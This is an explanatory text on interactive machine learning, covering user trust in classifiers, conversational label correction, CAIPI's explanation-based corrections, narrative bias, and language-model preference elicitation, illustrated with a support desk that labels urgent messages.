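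The 2020 experiment couldn't separate the effect of making corrections from that of expecting the system to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied the two independently, combining some of the 2020 data with data from new participants. The system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent throughout. Expecting the system to learn made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who didn't, but the two groups' estimates of its accuracy and trust in it did not differ significantly. These results weaken the 2020 evidence that corrections lower trust.

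Two more experiments used passages from computer science and history textbooks. Some participants could change which words the system treated as most important for identifying the subject. This had no effect on their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy, and people in all groups thought the system was improving even though its accuracy stayed constant. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the feedback being more subjective, since there is no single correct list of important words. But subjectivity may not be the whole explanation, because the task changed in other ways too and each passage still had a correct subject.

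Someone who trusts the classifier too little may keep a wrong label despite a justified challenge, while someone who trusts it too much may accept a wrong suggestion. Active learning makes the classifier's accuracy harder to judge, because people mostly see the items that are difficult for it. In Ghai and colleagues' study, people who saw only predictions rated their trust in the new model at 3.83 out of 5 and in the trained one at 2.71, although the trained one was far more accurate. With explanations, trust was 2.42 for the new model and 2.99 for the trained one, so people trusted the more accurate model more.

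The desk could instead show employees the classifier's accuracy on the random test set after each batch. If the classifier classifies 90 per cent of all messages correctly but only 60 per cent of those it selects for labelling, employees should see both figures.

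## How does training become a conversation?

When an employee labels altered versions of a message, the system has to infer from the labels which change mattered, though the employee could simply say which one it was. Dix and colleagues describe a person doing this in reply to a challenge, and argue that a model could learn from the reply as well as from the label.

### An exchange about three failed exports

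Suppose a support desk employee labels a new message about a failed export as routine. The system asks whether the employee is sure, and the employee says yes. The system then shows a very similar message from Monday, which the same employee labelled urgent. The employee keeps both labels and explains that the new failure affects far fewer people. The system searches for a past message that doesn't fit this explanation and finds an urgent one from last month about a problem that affected only three people. The employee replies that the customer had to pay wages that day.

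| Message | People affected | Deadline that day | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New: "Export is failing, please help" | 2 | No | Routine |
| Monday: "Export keeps failing, please help" | 300 | No | Urgent |
| Last month: "Export failing, can you help?" | 3 | Yes | Urgent |

An ordinary challenge would have ended when the employee confirmed the label. The system would have stored a label that still conflicted with its predictions, and might have challenged the next one like it. The longer exchange also gave the system two features that should affect its predictions for such messages.

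Only the first part of the exchange exists in working systems:

| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The system asks whether the employee is sure | Exists in skeptical learning |
| The system shows a conflicting message | Exists in Frank and CINCER |
| The employee corrects the new label or the old one | Exists in Frank and CINCER |
| The employee says how the two messages differ | Proposal |
| The system looks for a message that the stated difference doesn't explain | Proposal |
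| The model learns from the stated difference | Proposal, with some suggested algorithms |

### Why a difference is not two separate reasons

The system could record the employee's first reply as two reasons: the new message is routine because few people are affected, and Monday's is urgent because many are. Dix and colleagues warn that this overlooks what the two messages have in common, which nobody mentions when explaining a difference. Both messages report a failed export. Without that context, the second reason would also make a request for a new colour scheme urgent if it came from a company with 300 users.

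A classifier that adds up weighted features shows what the reply does and doesn't say. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j, and let mⱼ and nⱼ be its values in Monday's message and the new one. The difference between the two messages' urgency scores is

Σ wⱼ(mⱼ − nⱼ)

Any feature with the same value in both messages cancels out of the difference between their scores. The reply implies that the term for the number of people affected should account for most of the remaining difference. It gives no information about the weights for "export" and "failing". A separate reason for each message would be a claim about that message's whole score, including those words.

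This kind of classifier can't fully represent the reply, though, because a higher weight for the number of people would also raise the score of the request for a new colour scheme. A decision tree can limit the reply's effect to similar messages. Dix and colleagues suggest building the tree as usual, then moving up from the leaf where the new message ends up to the nearest branching point that covers both messages affecting many people and messages affecting few. The algorithm inserts a test for the number of people just above that point and rebuilds the branches below. If the tree has already separated failed exports from everything else, the new test applies only to failed exports, whereas a test at the top of the tree would apply to every message.

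### What a conversation needs

An active learning system can ask the employee 500 questions and update its classifier after each answer. This isn't anything like a conversation, because the employee can only answer. The exchange about the exports requires more of the system.

The system needs to remember what the employee has said, or it will bring up Monday's message again tomorrow. Dix and colleagues call for sessions that keep their context over several exchanges. Remembering how each person likes to be asked may also help. In the first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to a system's questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. The three-day follow-up had only three participants, so it can't show how common such preferences are.

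Both sides also need to be able to take the same actions. Dix and colleagues take this idea from a design principle called equal opportunity, which holds that either partner should be able to supply or change information where possible. If the system can ask for reasons or challenge a label with a conflicting message, the employee should be able to do the same when the system makes a prediction.

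People must be able to retract what they told the system. After seeing last month's message, the employee might decide that the number of people was never the real reason. If the system has already turned that remark into 20 training items, it has to delete those too, so it must record which items came from which reply. Dix and colleagues propose keeping versions of both the model and its explanations.

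Finally, each of the employee's replies has to affect the model. Dix and colleagues distinguish a short loop, in which a reply improves the system's next responses, from a long one, in which replies join the training data once someone has validated them.

### Correcting the system's reasons

One kind of reply about reasons already has a working algorithm. In Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the system explains its prediction and a person marks what is wrong with the explanation. They call this explanatory interactive learning, and their version of it, CAIPI, adds two steps to the active learning loop:

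1. The system chooses an item, predicts its label and shows which features most influenced the prediction.
2. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the irrelevant features.
3. The system makes copies of the item in which it varies each marked feature, and gives them all the same label.
4. The copies join the training data, and the system retrains the classifier.

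The explanations come from a method called LIME. For a text, LIME hides different combinations of words and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the classifier's predictions, f, by minimising

Σ k(x, x′)(f(x′) − g(x′))²

Here x is the original text, x′ is a version with some words hidden, and k gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. LIME limits how many words can have a weight in g, and the words that do are the explanation.

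Suppose the desk's classifier correctly predicts that "Payroll export failed this morning and wages are due today. Thanks, Priya" is urgent, and the explanation highlights "today" and "Priya". The employee marks "Priya" as irrelevant. The system might then add five copies of the message with other names to its training data, all labelled urgent. In a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, the copies' scores differ only because the names have different weights. Training the classifier to give all the copies the same label pushes those weights closer together, so the name matters less.

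In the last section, an employee had to label each variant. CAIPI copies the label without asking, because the person has already said that the feature doesn't matter. If an employee marks three words and the system makes five copies for each, one reply produces 15 training items. But if the employee marks "today" by mistake, the system adds five training messages labeled urgent in which wages are due next week or next month. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when the corrections may be unreliable.

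CAIPI asks for a correction to the explanation only when the person and the system agree on the label. If the prediction is wrong, it asks only for the right label. Dix and colleagues propose an exchange for cases where the two disagree, in which the person has to say why.

### Experiments with corrected explanations

Teso and Kersting tested whether such corrections can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. They added a small grey patch to a corner of each of 70,000 images of clothing. In the training images, the patch's shade revealed the type of clothing, but in the test images it was random. A neural network trained on these images was right only 48 per cent of the time. Adding one copy of each training image with a random patch raised its accuracy to 82 per cent. With more copies, it passed the 85 per cent reached by a rival method that penalises the network directly for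 using the marked pixels.

The result shows that the copies work, but the researchers got it without any conversation. They corrected every training image at once, which no annotator would do by hand.

A second experiment used small coloured grids and two rules. One rule required the four corners to have the same colour, and the other required three squares in the top row to all have different colours. Every grid satisfied both rules or neither, so labels alone could not show which rule the annotator had in mind, but simulated corrections could. A classifier designed to use few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. A standard classifier hardly changed, because nothing prevented it from using both rules at once. A person's reasons can therefore supply information that labels can't, but only if the model can use it.

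Teso and Kersting also ran CAIPI as a full active learning loop on posts from newsgroups about atheism and Christianity. A program made the corrections and never missed a wrong word. The corrections steadily brought the explanations closer to a list of relevant words that an algorithm had chosen.

The only human participants were 17 students, who watched a system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images but corrected nothing. They saw the same images, predictions and labels three times, with different explanations:

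| Explanations shown | Believed it had learned the right rule | Believed it had learned to classify correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 65% |
| Became correct | 65% | 76% |
| Stayed wrong | 12% | 29% |

The students used the explanations to tell apart systems whose predictions were identical. The study was small, and the rule involved just two squares, so people may find it harder to judge explanations of real messages.

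### Letting the person choose the subject

Even accurate explanations can mislead if the system always chooses which items to discuss. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this narrative bias. They created 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 clusters, and started the classifier with five labelled points. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing points around the red clusters the classifier had already found. The classifier's predictions there improved, so someone following the session would think it was doing well, although it had missed most of the other clusters.

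The model makes these mistakes with confidence, so active learning never requests labels for them. If the desk's classifier treats "free" as a sign of spam, a person could have a long and sensible discussion with it about outages without free trials ever coming up.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing a person a summary of the whole model and letting them choose the next example. Their prototype divides the data into ten groups and shows a typical item and the predicted label for each. An employee who sees that the classifier treats all messages about free offers as spam could reply with the counterexample "Our free trial ended early and nobody can log in".

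With this method, the classifier found the missing clusters and reached a higher F1 score with far fewer labels than with uncertainty sampling or random choice. But the user was a program that looked for the group with the most mistakes and always picked a misclassified point from it. To imitate less careful people, Popordanoska and colleagues also let it choose group i with probability

exp(θmᵢ) / Σ exp(θmⱼ)

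where mᵢ is the number of mistakes in the group and θ measures how well the user understands the summary. With two groups that contain ten and five mistakes, a user with θ = 1 picks the worse group 99 per cent of the time. With θ = 0.1, this falls to 62 per cent, and with θ = 0 the choice is random. The method still helped considerably at 0.1. Even this user could recognise a misclassified point once it had chosen a group, though, and an employee would have to search for one.

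Summaries take more effort to read than explanations of single items. The researchers suggest alternating between the two, for example by showing a summary when recent answers have barely changed the model. That would also make the exchange more like a conversation, because both sides could choose the subject.

### Teaching a classifier by chat

People can also explain their labels in a chat window. In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) had 60 crowd workers teach a program to sort news into four categories. The program asked which words in an article were relevant or irrelevant to its category and which other words would describe it. Each worker taught 20 articles and could test the program on new ones at any time.

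A session took 20 to 30 minutes and averaged 520 messages, about 200 of them from the worker. The average F1 score afterwards was only 0.48. The best workers raised their program's score from about 0.2 to 0.7, while the worst lowered it to 0.1. Workers who tested their program more often tended to get better results, and those who supplied more words from outside the articles tended to get worse ones.

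Chhibber and Law then added the same teaching to a classifier that had already learned from plenty of labelled articles, where it had a small and sometimes harmful effect. The classifier's F1 score was 0.890 without teaching, 0.901 with the best teacher's words and 0.872 with the worst teacher's. Combining everyone's words gave 0.884, slightly worse than using none.

The program followed a script for its questions and could interpret little beyond single words, while language models can generate questions about almost anything and use full-sentence answers.

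### Interviews by a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people and then predict their decisions about which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 either made up examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or for variety.

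Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes for the interview and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said. Li and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer and how fast this probability rose during the interview.

Interviews beat written descriptions in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat them on all three subjects, although the difference on the bread question could have been due to chance. For the articles, interviews also beat both kinds of labelling. People found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

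One advantage of an interview is that it can reveal what people don't know they have left out. People who wrote descriptions of their taste in articles rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they had covered their preferences. Their average rating fell from 5.3 before they saw the test cases to 3.9 afterwards. At the desk, a manager defining "urgent" might forget about expired trials until asked about them.

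These interviews lacked much of what a conversation needs. People were told not to ask follow-up questions, because the chatbot couldn't respond to them. GPT-4 also had no method for choosing its questions beyond an instruction to ask the most informative one.

### Choosing a question by what the answer would reveal

Later systems calculate the expected information from each question. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculation that BALD applies to a committee of classifiers, but replaces the classifiers with guesses about what the person has in mind. Each guess gives a prediction of the person's answer, and the expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

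Suppose the desk's system has four guesses about what a manager means by "urgent". Under two of them any outage counts, and under the other two only an outage on a paid account does. The system could ask the manager one of these questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" under each guess | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is an outage on a free account urgent? | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
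| Should urgent messages be answered first? | 0.99 for all four | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Does the tone of a message matter? | 0.5 for all four | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

If the system used only the entropy of the average, it would rate the question about tone as highly as the first, even though the answer wouldn't help it choose between its guesses. Ambiguous messages cause the same problem in active learning.

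BED-LLM uses a language model to write the guesses and the questions and to predict the answers. It also throws out any guess that contradicts an earlier answer. Choudhury and colleagues tested these parts on the game Twenty Questions, with 100 things to guess in each category. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o simply asks | 45% | 45% | 34% |
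| GPT-4o judges which of several questions is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Entropy of the average only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full formula, but keeping contradictory guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The full method performed best with all six language models tested. The fourth row shows how poorly a language model can keep track of a conversation. GPT-4o made guesses that earlier answers had ruled out, even though all of those answers were in its input.

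A language model also supplied the answers to the questions. Preferences are less clear-cut than facts about animals, so Choudhury and colleagues ran a second test in which the system asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended films to 200 simulated users. The full method improved the recommendations too. Using only the entropy of the average was no better than letting the model ask questions freely, presumably because many questions about taste have unpredictable answers.

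*VISTA* (2026) narrows the aim further by picking survey questions according to how much they are expected to reveal about the specific answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question at the start was expected to reveal. At the desk, such a system would ask only questions that help it predict labels, and would ask fewer when a manager's views were easy to predict.

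A system can also tell the person what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that has learned a task from demonstrations, such as carrying a cup of coffee. The demonstrations may show clearly that it should avoid a laptop but not how far it should stay from people. The robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop and discards its estimate for people. It then asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in their distance from people, and to concentrate on that distance.

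This reverses the exchange about the exports, because the system now names the feature that separates two similar items. In simulations, discarding the unreliable estimates did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, this step and the explanation each helped, more so together. The calculation assumes that people who hear the explanation ignore every other feature, so if someone rejects a path because it passes too close to the laptop, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about people.

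### Fewer questions but longer answers

The value of a question is the expected quality of the result after the answer, minus the quality the system could achieve without asking. If the desk's system would be right 60 per cent of the time without an answer and 90 per cent of the time with one, the question's value is 0.3. A question about a customer's time zone may teach the system something, but it wastes the employee's time if the answer never changes the message's label.

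In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask useful questions about images. They removed up to 15 details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, training raised the share recovered from 28 to 78 per cent. When the models could not ask questions, the share was about 14 per cent with or without training, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

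They then tested the model on 76 people. Each person described a photograph and answered questions for as long as they liked, and a program then generated an image from the result. Everyone did three rounds with the trained model and three with the original.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
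| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People saved time and got better images, but they read and wrote more. Counting questions would therefore exaggerate how much effort they saved, much as counting labels does in active learning. The gains in similarity are also small, given that the maximum score is 1.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so every question had a definite answer. An employee who is still working out what "urgent" means has nothing like that to check.

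### Vague answers and convenient reasons

Even with a clear answer such as "Far fewer people are affected," the system can only place the boundary between routine and urgent somewhere from 2 to 300 people. If it asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, three more answers narrow the 298 possible boundaries to about 37, and nine are enough to find the exact one. But the employee may have no exact boundary in mind, and would then be making one up.

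People also state rules that they don't follow. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A system that treated the rule as final would have wrongly rejected the ".edu" address. The desk's system could show the employee the conflict and ask whether to keep the rule or the later answer.

When a system questions a mistaken label, the employee who gave it can nearly always find a difference that seems to justify it, because any two messages differ in some way. A system that accepts every such reason would learn the mistake more thoroughly than it would from the label alone.

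The desk can check an employee's explanation of the difference against other messages. Suppose its records contain 40 failed exports that affected fewer than ten people and had no deadline, and employees labelled 34 of them urgent. The explanation then doesn't match how the desk usually decides. Either the new label is wrong, or the desk has changed how it decides and the old labels need correcting. The system could also ask the employee to label a few similar messages without mentioning the explanation.

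### When the system leads the person

A good conversation can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of the people, an assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making its recommendations. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen. One, for example, proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

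| | Without questions | With questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions had good reason to accept more recommendations, because theirs took account of their preferences, but that didn't justify accepting ones that broke a requirement. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty recommendations stayed about the same, at 22 and 24 percentage points, so the questions made people more willing to accept both kinds without making them better at spotting mistakes.

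People were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than in a part it hadn't (43 per cent). They seem to have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had handled that part properly. Yet they rated their trust in the assistant no higher than the other group did, so a desk that only surveyed its employees' trust might miss the effect.

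Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed by GPT-4 swayed people's judgments and found no sign that it did. People it had interviewed judged the test cases much as others did who had only written a description. But GPT-4 only asked for people's views, while a system that challenges labels argues against them. Dix and colleagues warn that a system capable of real dialogue may become more persuasive. They cite DebunkBot, a chatbot that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence. DebunkBot argued for the truth, but a classifier trained on wrong labels could argue just as fluently for its mistakes. It is therefore safer for the system just to show the conflicting messages.

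### Does a remark change the model?

In Li and colleagues' interviews, GPT-4 learned nothing permanent. The answers stayed in its context window, the text a language model can take into account when it replies, and its weights did not change. If an employee tells such a system that failures affecting few people are routine, the remark can influence later predictions in that session. It won't help in the next session, or when a colleague labels messages, unless the system saves it and supplies it again. Even within the session, the model may fail to use it, as GPT-4o failed to use earlier answers in Twenty Questions.

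A remark in the context window can still be part of training in the broad sense, as long as it changes what the system does. Deleting the remark is also easier than removing its influence from a model's weights. CAIPI's corrections last longer, but undoing one means finding the altered copies and retraining.

The desk could use both. The system could save the employee's explanation as an instruction for the language model that labels messages first. Once a second person has approved the explanation, the system could also turn it into labelled examples for the classifier. These would include requests for new colour schemes from large companies, so that the classifier doesn't learn the reason without its context.

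Either way, the desk can check whether the reply had any effect by running the same test messages through the system before the exchange and again in a new session afterwards. Predictions for small export failures without a deadline should move towards routine, and predictions for unrelated messages should stay the same.
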